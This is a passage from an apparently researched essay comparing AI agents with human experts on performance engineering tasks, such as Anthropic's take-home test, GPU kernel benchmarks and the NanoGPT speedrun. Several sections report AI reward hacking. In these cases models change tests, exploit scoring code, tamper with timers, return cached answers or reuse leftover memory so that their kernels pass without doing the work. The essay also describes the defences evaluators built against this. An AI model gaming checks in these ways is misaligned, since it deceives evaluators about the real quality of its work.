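After that, memory reads limit the speed. The program reads from the tree 256 × 16 = 4,096 times and the chip allows two reads per cycle, so the reads alone take at least 2,048 cycles. To get below that, an engineer has to notice that the top four levels of the tree hold only one, two, four and eight values, which the program can read once and reuse.

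By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone on the four-hour test, so Hume made a two-hour version that started from the point where Opus 4 began to struggle.

Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark for that version in under an hour. It then concluded, as most people do, that the memory limit was insurmountable, and stopped. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit in time to match the best human score of about 1,790 cycles.

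In that tie, the person had help from Claude 4, and Claude had a hint from the man who wrote the test. Opus 4.5's score of 1,579 cycles after two hours in Anthropic's own harness is better evidence that it had overtaken the candidates. An improved harness later got it down to 1,363 cycles after many hours, which was still "substantially" behind the best human solution. Anthropic did not disclose that solution's cycle count.

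### Results since the test became public

At least one later model has gone well below 1,363 cycles. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard, described in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, that lists some model runs for reference. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles in three hours, and Claude Fable 5 reached 999 in a single four-hour run.

People have also beaten Anthropic's published figure. In *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), an entrant explains how to reach 1,218 cycles, mostly by writing a small compiler that automatically packs the chip's instructions together. Another entrant spent four days and finished at 1,524 cycles (*Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached almost exactly the same score in about two hours, according to *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*.

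| Who | Time | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Best job candidate, with help from Claude 4 | 2 hours | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's harness | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| GPT-5.4 in one session | about 2 hours | 1,523 |
| One entrant to the open challenge | 4 days | 1,524 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's harness | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

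It is unclear whether Fable 5 has overtaken the best person, because the score it would have to beat is still secret. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a blog post published about two weeks after the test's release and months before Fable 5 came out, says that a solution below 1,000 cycles is possible and outlines how to reach it. Fable 5's score may therefore be close to what the best people had already achieved, though Fable 5 took only four hours.

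The 999 figure also has weaknesses as evidence. It comes from one run, which Paradigm warns may not be reproducible. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5, people had posted detailed solutions online, so its training data may have included some of them. That is unlikely for Opus 4.6, which came out only weeks after the test did. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, reached 1,103 cycles using four copies of Opus 4.6 that shared notes and had no internet access.

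The leaderboard doesn't show what people can do unaided either. Paradigm counts 650 players and 11,757 runs, but its rules don't forbid AI help, so AI may have written the code behind a score listed under a person's name.

### One program, two speedups

The same solution's speedup can be about eight times as large when measured from slower starting code. The public version of the test begins with a program that takes 147,734 cycles, while the two-hour version gave candidates a faster program that took 18,532.

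| Result | Cycles | Speedup from 147,734 | Speedup from 18,532 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in two hours | 1,790 | 82.5x | 10.4x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours | 1,487 | 99.3x | 12.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved harness | 1,363 | 108.4x | 13.6x |
| Claude Fable 5 | 999 | 147.9x | 18.6x |

Opus 4.5's best program is a 108x improvement by one measure and 13.6x by the other. The larger number includes gains Claude did not make, because Anthropic's runs used the two-hour version and began at 18,532.

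Opus 4.5's best program is 1.31 times as fast as the best candidate's two-hour program (1,790 ÷ 1,363), and this ratio doesn't depend on the starting code. Claims comparing people with machines should therefore use it, though it is much smaller than 108x and still compares many hours of machine time with two hours of human time.

Another way to estimate headroom is to calculate the fastest the program could run. The entrant who reached 1,218 cycles counted about 16 arithmetic operations for each number at each step, or 65,536 in all. The chip can do 60 per cycle, which gives a floor of about 1,092 cycles and puts the entrant within 12% of the limit. But the floor assumed one particular way of doing the calculation, and Fable 5's score is below it. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains that rearranging the calculation can reduce the number of operations, and so lower the floor. An estimate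 like this can therefore understate the remaining headroom if it overlooks a better method.

An agent's code can be much faster than the starting code and still slower than code written by people. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked agents to speed up kernels for ordinary Arm processors and compared the results with code that experts had written for the same operations. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The middle column is the agent's score divided by the starting code's score.

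| Source of the expert code | Agent's speedup over the starting code | Agent's speed relative to the expert code |
|---|---|---|
| ncnn, a general library for running neural networks (23 kernels) | 11x | 2.57x |
| llama.cpp, a program for running language models (26 kernels) | 14x | 1.78x |
| SIMD Loops, a set of short routines from Arm (24 kernels) | 3.3x | 1.56x |
| KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned kernels (6 kernels) | 20x | 0.70x |

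The agent's biggest speedup, 20x, came on KleidiAI, the only set where it lost to the experts. The six kernels in that set had very slow starting code and very good human solutions. Anyone who saw only the middle column would think KleidiAI was the agent's greatest success. Six kernels is a small sample, though, and the agent did beat the experts on two of them.

### Why longer deadlines favour people

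A short time limit puts people at a disadvantage before they write any code. Hume found that candidates typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If they had eight hours, that reading would take only an eighth of their time. A model reads the code much faster, so it starts with a lead, but that lead is weak evidence of how good its solution will eventually be.

Models also tend to stop improving. One entrant had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write successive versions of the program, keeping the best ones to build on in the next round. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* reports 2,160 cycles after about 30 minutes and $3 of computing. Another two hours reduced that by four cycles.

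The reason is probably the memory limit. Gemini's final score of 2,156 is about 5% above the 2,048 cycles that a program needs if it reads every value separately. Claude Opus 4 finished at 2,164 after many hours, which is nearly the same place. Neither model seems to have found the trick of reusing the top of the tree, and without it, extra hours could only tidy up what was left. A person who gets stuck there can sleep on it, read about similar problems or ask a colleague. (Opus 4.5 needed the hint.)

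But a plateau may come from the search program rather than the model. With Opus 4.6 in OpenEvolve, the same search program the Gemini entrant used, Qu and colleagues only got down to 2,740 cycles after testing 363 versions. When they let a single copy of the model decide what to try and when to test it, it reached 1,350 cycles after 56 tests. The best job candidate's result falls between the two and is far better than the first.

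Switching models can help too. GPT-5.4 was stuck at 1,347 cycles for about an hour. The person running it then gave the code to Opus 4.6, which quickly reached 1,280 before it also got stuck.

Evaluators also have to decide whether an agent should work continuously through a long time limit or start afresh many times and keep its best result. If a half-hour attempt had a 5% chance of finding the key idea (an invented figure), four attempts in two hours would find it 19% of the time, and 16 attempts in eight hours would find it 56% of the time. If the chance were zero, more attempts wouldn't help. Restarting therefore works best on problems that need some luck, while continuous work is better when each step builds on the last. A fair test would let the agent use whichever works better, because a person would also be free to choose.

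### RE-Bench and its successors

On the seven machine-learning engineering tasks in METR's RE-Bench (2024), agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had 32. The hiring test suggests this might happen because agents need less time to get started, while people keep finding improvements after agents have run out of them.

Those agents are now several generations old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives newer results from METR's logs, in which each run is scored only as a pass or a fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed about 45% of the time, Opus 4.5 about 62% and Opus 4.6 about 97%, and Anthropic released all three within five months of each other. When pass rates are near 100%, the tasks no longer separate the best models. Pass rates also can't be used to judge whether an expert with 32 hours would still produce better work, because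 a run that barely passes counts the same as an outstanding one.

RE-Bench was also unusually easy to cheat on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model eventually used a scoring exploit in every run of one RE-Bench task. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another METR task set. One likely reason is that the model could see the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to exploit and may have given the model the idea. METR also mentions that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the two sets used different harnesses.

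The hiring test had the same trouble. On the first day of the open challenge, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid, because language models had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Paradigm's leaderboard now runs each program on nine new sets of random numbers, scores it on its worst result, and keeps the submitted code separate from the scoring.

Some surprising shortcuts are legitimate, though. On the data-rearranging exercise that Hume tried as a replacement, Opus 4.5 at first avoided the rearrangement by reorganising the whole calculation. This was a legitimate solution that Hume hadn't thought of, but it would not have worked on the real problem behind the exercise, so Hume changed the exercise to rule it out.

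Newer tests run longer and give the agent less information. Bespoke Labs built AutoResearchExam, a set of 29 machine-learning research tasks that last 24 hours each. Agents can see their score on one set of data but are judged on another that they never see. The models' ranking changes with the length of time considered, so whether a model does better than a person can also depend on the deadline.

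Few people will work for days or weeks on a test, so evaluators usually estimate the human time for the longest tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes a programming task from MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch, that Claude Opus 4.7 completed in 14 hours for $251. The two organisations believe it would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 6 to 49 times as long as the model took. The range is wide because the human time is a guess, but even at the low end the model is much faster.

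Other evaluators compare AI with work that experts have already finished. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, given up to 12 hours to improve a working program, beat the expert's solution on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks. This is a strong result against existing code, but it doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would beat the same experts if they also had 12 hours and an incentive to make their programs faster.

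### What a sound human baseline needs

A comparison needs enough participants, and their number matters most when the claim is about the best of them. Suppose that scores on a test like Hume's follow a bell curve with an average of 4,000 cycles and a standard deviation of 800 (invented figures).

| People tested | Median score | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 4,000 | 2,770 |
| 100 | about 4,000 | 1,990 |
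| 1,000 | about 4,000 | 1,410 |

A model that scores 1,900 would beat the typical person in all three cases. It would probably also beat the best of ten people, but almost certainly lose to the best of a thousand. The best human score is a best-of-k result, where k is the number of people who took part. We can therefore learn a good deal about typical skill from an RNA design test with 57 people, but much less about the limits of human ability.

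Hume's candidates were applying for jobs in performance engineering, and some of the strongest came straight from university. They are a reasonable stand-in for the people Anthropic might hire, but most of them are not among the engineers it already employs. Ability also varies very widely. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* (2026) describes an attempt by someone who had never optimised a kernel before, and whose final program took almost twice as many cycles as the 1,218-cycle one.

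A flat fee for taking part gives people little reason to keep looking for small gains, while a model keeps working for as long as its harness runs it. Hume's candidates were applying for a job, and many worked past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves. This makes the hiring test a better guide to human ability than most paid studies would be. A good paid study would offer a bonus based on the score as well as a fee for people's time.

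**Familiarity with the problem.** Everyone who took the hiring test was new to its imaginary chip. This was fair to the candidates, but their results probably understate how well an engineer would do after years of working with a real chip. For a company deciding whether to give a job to a model, the relevant comparison is with people who already know the code. The imaginary chip is also simpler than a real one. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* lists several difficulties of real compiler work that the test leaves out, such as instructions that take different lengths of time, but still calls the test an "OK proxy".

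Evaluators can allow AI help or ban it, as long as they say which they did, and ideally they would report scores with and without it. Hume let candidates use AI from the beginning, so the "human" scores from 2024 and 2025 reflect different assistants as well as different people. The effect can be large. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* describes an entrant who got down to 2,700 cycles, then guided Claude Code to a version in the 1500s.

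*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), published in November, compares people who could use AI with AI working alone. Each of its seven tasks is to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices or rebooks flights. The builder has to question a simulated customer to find out what the business needs, so the tasks are less tightly specified than a speed test. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours, and could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The AI-only result is the average of three builds by Opus 4.8.

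| Task | The two people | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Check invoices | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 0.45 and 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations | 0.43 and 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43 and 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Handle airline bookings | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about customer records | 0.51 and 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Help bank customers | 0.09 and 0.21 | 0.09 |

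Opus 4.8 beat the average of the two people on three of the seven tasks, but it beat the better of the two on only one. On six tasks, the gap between the two people's scores was larger than the gap between their average and the model's score. With so few participants, replacing one of them could easily reverse the result on a task. The comparison also favours the model a little, because all three builds were successful, while an employer would have to deal with failed ones too.

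One advantage of the design is that people competed against the same model that assisted them, so the difference between the scores is roughly what a person adds to Opus 4.8. People raised the score a great deal on checking invoices but lowered it on making slides. Part of their contribution may have been asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Opus 5, which did best among the models.

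## Writing faster code for AI chips

Kernel engineers make code run faster on real AI chips, as the candidates in Anthropic's hiring test did for an imaginary one. Most of these chips are GPUs, processors that can carry out thousands of calculations at once but often sit idle waiting for data.

Much of the job is therefore moving less data. Suppose a program applies three simple operations, one after another, to a gigabyte of numbers. If each operation has its own kernel, the chip reads and writes the whole gigabyte three times, moving 6 GB in total. An engineer can fuse the three into one kernel that reads each number once, does all the arithmetic and writes the result, moving only 2 GB. On NVIDIA's B200 chip, whose memory moves 8 terabytes a second, this cuts the time from 0.75 to 0.25 milliseconds.

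Engineers also look for places to use special instructions. Each new generation of chips has hardware for particular jobs, such as multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers or copying data in the background. Until standard software libraries support these features, a custom kernel can be several times faster.

This work suits automatic search because a program can check each new kernel by timing it and comparing its output with that of slow but trusted code. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TTT-Discover that makes 25,600 attempts at one problem for about $500.

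Timing kernels can still become a bottleneck. Amazon's kernel-writing system runs over a thousand agents at once. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that early on, the agents were queuing for GPUs that were only about 13% busy, because each agent held a chip while it compiled its code. After the team moved compiling out of the queue and made some other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels per hour.

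### Against standard library code

The easiest baseline to beat is PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write their models. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a model can write a faster kernel that does the same thing as a given piece of PyTorch code. PyTorch's ordinary mode runs operations one at a time and does little fusing, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates that the PyTorch code for KernelBench's single operations takes 4.3 times the minimum time possible on the hardware, and that the code for its complete neural networks takes 54.6 times the minimum. A model could therefore make one of those networks run ten times faster, and it would still take more than five times the minimum.

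KernelBench-Mega, a harder related benchmark, starts from PyTorch code that is already optimised. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that Claude Fable 5 achieved an 18.71x speedup on it, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 14.4x, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 11.14x and GPT-5.5 at 4.34x. Fable 5 fused all the work of producing one token (a word or part of a word) into a single kernel, while the other high-scoring entries used between 4 and 14. This is impressive engineering, but it does not show that Fable 5 broke a human record, because the speedup is measured against library code and the list includes no hand-written human kernels.

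A contest entry from the Chinese company Intellifusion shows how much the result depends on what the agents' code is compared with. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write three kernels for running large language models. They timed the kernels against PyTorch and against FlashInfer, a library of kernels that specialists wrote for this purpose. The last column below divides the first by the second, so it is approximate.

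| Kernel | Agents' speedup over PyTorch | FlashInfer's speedup over PyTorch | Agents' speedup over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (sends each token to a few parts of the model) | 93x | 47x | 2.0x |
| Sparse attention (looks only at selected earlier tokens) | 181x | 10x | 18x |
| Top-k indexer (does the selecting) | 1,101x | 52x | 21x |

The 1,101x speedup comes from skipping unnecessary work. The indexer has to pick the 2,048 most relevant tokens, but 69 of the 128 test cases had no more than 2,048 to choose from. The agents' kernel detects these cases and skips the scoring, while the PyTorch code scores the tokens anyway. This is a legitimate gain wherever short inputs are common, but a good engineer would also have found it quickly.

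### Against code by experts

GPU MODE, a site where kernel programmers compete, held a public contest on TriMul, an operation in the protein-folding program AlphaFold. TTT-Discover entered afterwards. It keeps training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on this one problem while trying to solve it. The times are in microseconds.

| Chip | Best person | TTT-Discover | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,531 | 2,198 | 2.06x |
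| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 | 1.18x |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 | 914 | 1.14x |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 | 1.62x |

This result was superhuman by the public-record standard when it appeared. The H100 comparison is the fairest test, because the system tuned its kernel on that chip and the best person was unusually good. The runner-up on the H100 took 2,368 microseconds, so the best person's lead over the runner-up was larger than TTT-Discover's lead over the best person.

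The method mattered more than the model. In tests by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the best of 25,600 attempts by the same model without the extra training took 5,390 microseconds to run, slower than the fifth-best human entry. On a second contest task, an attention kernel for AMD chips, TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry.

Other AI systems have since reported faster TriMul kernels, including 1,114 microseconds in *Aster* (2026) and 1,030 in *K-Search* (2026). These results are hard to rank, partly because measured times can change with the software used. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) re-timed TTT-Discover's H100 kernel with different software and got 1,262 microseconds instead of 1,161, a difference about half the size of TTT-Discover's original lead over the best human. The K-Search team also timed its kernel on its own machines after the contest had closed.

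Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, is a harder target because specialists have spent years on it. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye et al., 2026), an agent at NVIDIA worked on an attention kernel for seven days without human help. It tried more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the best open-source version. For some shorter texts, the lead was within measurement noise.

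This gain of a few per cent is stronger evidence of skill than the 18.71x speedup on KernelBench-Mega, because both human kernels had taken months of work and left little room for improvement. The agent's kernel also did well on inputs that the agent had not tuned it for, beating cuDNN in 68 of 80 settings and FlashAttention-4 in 74. But the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code throughout. We don't know how fast its kernel would have been without that code, or how much faster the experts could have made theirs with another week.

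Comparisons like this also depend on which expert code the evaluators include. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes agent-written attention kernels whose advantage shrinks as the baseline gets stronger. On NVIDIA's newest chips, they are only 1.07 times as fast as the fastest kernel available for each setting, and cuDNN is faster than them on two common kinds of workload. *KernelShift* reports a similar result on ordinary processors, where the agent's code was slower than Arm's hand-tuned code.

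The "expert code" used as a baseline may itself have been written by AI. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports matching or beating the expert implementation in 18 of 22 configurations, but its reference implementations for one generation of chips came from K-Search, an AI system, and some of those for the next generation came from NVIDIA's Kernel Design Agents. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of agents wrote a kernel 3.54 times as fast as a published one. The agents began by porting newer kernels that other developers had released, and on a closely related chip the port alone gave a 1.96x speedup. As agents' kernels enter public libraries, it will get harder to find a purely human baseline.

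### Against the limits of the chip

One yardstick needs no human opponent. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and the chip can do each only so fast. The shortest possible running time is therefore

T_min = max(arithmetic ÷ arithmetic speed, data ÷ memory speed)

In the example of the three fused operations, moving the data takes at least 0.25 milliseconds, so optimizing the arithmetic further would not make the code faster.

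*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 235 problems that measures how close kernels come to this limit ("SOL" stands for "speed of light"). The researchers built it because they considered speedup a poor measure of a kernel's quality. Across their test cases, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with how close the kernel came to the limit (r = 0.10). A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the limit allows.

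Their score compares the kernel's time T_k with the limit and with a baseline time T_b:

S = (T_b − T_min) ÷ [(T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)]

A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds and the limit is 1 millisecond, a kernel that takes 2.5 milliseconds scores 0.86.

On 11 November 2026, Amazon's CompoundingKernel ranked first on all three boards it had entered, out of the benchmark's four. It uses Claude Opus 5.5 for every agent. The table compares its average speedup over the baseline with the speedup a perfect kernel would have.

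| Board | Score | CompoundingKernel | Perfect kernel | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 0.823 | 4.0x | about 10x | about 2.5x |
| Fused operations | 0.819 | 3.6x | about 10x | about 2.8x |
| Low-precision operations | 0.910 | 9.2x | about 38x | about 4x |

The best score is on the board where the kernels are furthest from the limit, because the baseline there is so slow that a kernel can remove most of the wasted time and still take four times as long as a perfect one. Some failures also don't show up in the averages. On 21 of the 209 problems the speedup was below 1.5x, and on two the system's kernel was slower than the baseline.

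Even a perfect kernel might not reach the theoretical time, because a real chip slows down when it gets hot or reaches its power limit. A kernel could also in principle beat that time by exploiting a pattern in the contents of the inputs, since the calculation uses only their size. The remaining gap therefore doesn't measure how far AI is from a great engineer.

The benchmark has no human score either. NVIDIA produced the baseline with its own AI agents, which could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and most of the rival systems that Qu and colleagues list also use AI agents. First place therefore shows that CompoundingKernel is better than other automated systems, but not how an expert would do on the same 235 problems. Few companies could spare experts to find out. The agents' most useful advantage may be their ability to cover so many problems, since a person who could beat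 them on any one kernel would still need years to work through all 235.

### An open contest with two tracks

The contest at the 2026 MLSys conference tested how much human direction still helps. It drew 245 submissions, and according to *FastKernels* (2026) the teams had 13 weeks to optimise five kernels for NVIDIA's B200. *Technical Report* (2026), by one of the entrants, describes the two tracks. In the full-agent track, the agent had to produce the kernel entirely by itself. In the agent-assisted track, people and agents could work together in any way, and the team submitted the finished code.

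The organisers ranked the tracks separately. A team from the University of Washington came first in the full-agent track for one type of attention and second in the assisted track for the same type. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the assisted entry as placing "behind the hands-off one", but the assisted kernel could easily be the faster of the two if it faced stronger rivals. The scores for that task also used a simple reference program as the baseline, so a high score does not guarantee that a kernel beats FlashInfer's.

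The mixture-of-experts task allows a closer comparison, because its scores are speedups over FlashInfer.

| Entry | Human role | Time | Speedup over FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the agent-assisted track | People and agents could share the work | 13 weeks | 1.68x |
| Luo and colleagues | Directed the agents, wrote no code | 13 weeks | 1.71x |
| NVIDIA's AVO agent, outside the contest | None during the run | 24 hours | 1.60x |

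The first two figures come from the official evaluation. Chen and colleagues measured the third on what appear to be the same 19 test cases, so a gap of this size could partly reflect differences in measurement. Even so, a day of unattended work came within about 6% of what teams achieved with human direction and a three-month deadline.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that one team's AI agents produced slower kernels on their own than with human help. People helped mostly by curating reference material, interpreting measurements and deciding which versions to keep.

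In the assisted entries whose methods we know best, people wrote no kernel code. Kamahori's team mostly gave one-sentence directions, such as telling the agent to use the chip's matrix hardware for a certain step. Luo and colleagues intervened when their agents kept making small tweaks after progress had stalled, abandoned good changes because of unrelated bugs, or didn't look hard enough for existing examples. Luo's team thinks even limited knowledge of the field can be enough to redirect the agents.

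Software can do at least part of the job that people did in the contest. AVO includes an AI supervisor that detects when the agent is stuck and proposes new directions. When the NVIDIA team switched the supervisor off, the mixture-of-experts kernel that the agent produced in a day took 484 microseconds to run instead of 327.

The contest had no track for people working without AI, so its results don't show whether agents beat unaided experts. They show only that agents with little or no direction are competitive with teams that direct their agents more.

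### Speedups that proved false

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced one of the first systems of this kind. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system had sped up 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks and gains of 50x or more on a few operations.

Some of the speedups were not real. Outside programmers who tried the kernels found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test, and Sakana acknowledged it within days. The test ran trusted code first to compute the correct answer, which could still be in the chip's memory when the new kernel ran, so a kernel could pass the check without doing the work. Sakana said it had made its tests more robust, and Lange's group published a paper on sounder testing later that year.

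Other projects had the same problem as Sakana. In Luo's project, early versions of the mixture-of-experts kernel appeared to be more than 1,000 times as fast as PyTorch because they stored an earlier answer and returned it again. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions from their own agents, 14.5% of the total, as scoring exploits. Some hid work from the timer or tampered with the timer. The most common kind, with 259 cases, did the arithmetic less precisely than the task required.

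False gains can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Qu and colleagues cite a stricter re-test of KernelBench in which the best model's speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, which means its code was actually slower than PyTorch.

Evaluators have responded by making the tests harder to cheat on. SOL-ExecBench runs each kernel in a separate process with fresh random inputs in new memory locations, and checks for changes to the timing functions. A language model searches the code for suspicious patterns, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. Amazon's team added further checks, including tests on input sizes that the benchmark doesn't use. In one case, these checks led the team to reject a kernel with a 1.62x speedup because it failed on extreme values, and to accept one that ran at about half the baseline's speed.

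The 2026 results that went through checks like these deserve much more trust than Sakana's figures did. Still, there is no sharp line between a clever optimisation and an exploit, especially when the optimisation lowers numerical precision. For example, TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel stores some numbers at reduced precision. The contest rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could cause numerical problems in a full model.

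Passing a test also doesn't prove that a kernel is correct. CompoundingKernel's programs have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and its agents write them faster than anyone can read them. A company that wanted to use them would have to rely on testing or have experts review them. Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026) say in *FlashInfer-Bench* that putting AI-written kernels into working systems remains difficult.

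### Whether the kernels contain new ideas

In 2025 METR judged that agents' kernels were less novel than those of the best experts. The 2026 results show that an agent can beat expert code, but they don't show whether agents' kernels are still less novel.

The TriMul contest supports METR's view most directly. Its organisers reviewed TTT-Discover's kernel and called its approach "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". The kernel fused more of the operations than people had managed to, and used an existing library for the large matrix multiplication.

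AVO's improvements are more intricate but similar in kind. One example, which an expert would recognise as excellent tuning, involves registers, the chip's fastest storage. FlashAttention-4 divides a fixed supply of them among groups of threads that handle different steps, and the agent's kernel inherited that split. The agent found that one group was running out while another had plenty to spare, so it moved a few registers across. This made the kernel 2.1% faster in one of the two modes the agent was optimising.

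None of the agents' results described so far changes how people think about an operation as much as the original FlashAttention did. Ordinary attention builds a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which is over a billion entries for a text of 32,768 tokens. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks and keeps running totals, so the chip never has to store the whole table. Every later attention kernel discussed here builds on that idea.

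The agents also make larger changes. On one of the SOL-ExecBench problems, CompoundingKernel had reached a speedup of 9.7x when it rewrote the attention step for the newest hardware. The rewrite at first cut the speedup to 1.5x, so a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded it. CompoundingKernel instead kept working on it, combined it with parts of another kernel, and reached 14x two steps later and eventually 27x.

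Requiring new ideas can also be too strict a test. Most human kernel engineers never invent anything like FlashAttention, and a company saves the same amount from a faster kernel whether or not the idea behind it is new. The lack of new ideas matters more for forecasting. If agents mainly combine and refine techniques that people have published, their gains on each operation will reach the kind of ceiling that Cunningham and Shetty's model assumes. CompoundingKernel's progress slowed in this way, with the first 2% of the kernels it tested producing 81% of the total gain.

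## Speeding up the training of small language models

Besides using faster kernels, a team can shorten a training run by changing the design of the model, the length of the texts it trains on, or the optimiser, which is the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of text. The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in May 2024, allows all of these changes and publishes the code behind every record.

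Contestants train a small language model on eight NVIDIA H100 chips until it predicts unseen web text with a loss of 3.28 or less, and the shortest training time wins. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so 3.28 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 27. The model has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), like the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

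In April 2026 METR analysed the first 77 records. Thirty-six contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Bakouch (2026), an engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, reported in *the era of (auto) research* that by 1 July there were 84 records and the time was down to 1.32 minutes.

Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed elsewhere. With Claude's help, METR sorted the records by where each idea came from and how obvious it was. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work added a further factor of 3.0, and inventions added 1.6. But the easy borrowing happened early, and only one of the first 20 records depended on an invention, compared with a third of the records since January 2025. Matching the full 31x speedup from the original code would mostly show that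 a model knew the literature, while even a small gain on today's code is hard to find.

The competition tests model design and training methods as well as engineering. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that together saved roughly 28 seconds. About 19 of those seconds came from changes to the model or its training method, and the other nine came from making the code run more efficiently.

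### Four records with an agent's name on them

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. The agents, Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station, were specialised research systems rather than ordinary coding assistants. Locus fused a kernel, for example, and Station started training on shorter texts. Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

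METR judged all four contributions to be shallow or moderate, and none rested on an invention. It also warned that four cases cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people, because many recent human records are similar. Even if agents invented something in a third of their records, as people recently have, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no inventions in four records ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20).

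The list of records also leaves out failures by both people and agents. METR could not tell how many attempts each agent had made, how much compute it had used or how closely people had directed it. One human contributor told METR they had tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and most failed before one set a record. So we can't tell from the list whether people or agents succeed more often per attempt.

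### What $10,000 buys

METR avoided the problem of unseen failures by running agents itself and logging everything they tried. In July it reported on six models that started from the 78th record, which trains a small language model in about 86 seconds. The agents worked autonomously for up to five days, with 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 each, including computing. When METR re-timed the results, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 had made it about 1% faster after trying around 650 variants.

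To estimate what people would have achieved for the same money, METR asked two prolific contributors how long six of their records had taken. They remembered spending about 142 hours for a combined gain of 9.8%. From this and other estimates, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce a gain of about 4%, well over twice the best agent's gain.

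The estimate of the human cost is uncertain, however. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the average record in the interviews took. If the true human cost is $5,000 for each 1%, people are still ahead at a budget of $10,000, but only by 2% to 1.5%. At METR's highest estimate, $10,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8 would stay ahead up to a budget of about $14,400.

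The speedrun's contributors are also unusually good. By METR's July count, ten of the 38 account for 90% of the total speedup, and they have had two years to build on one another's work. An agent that beat them would meet the public-record standard.

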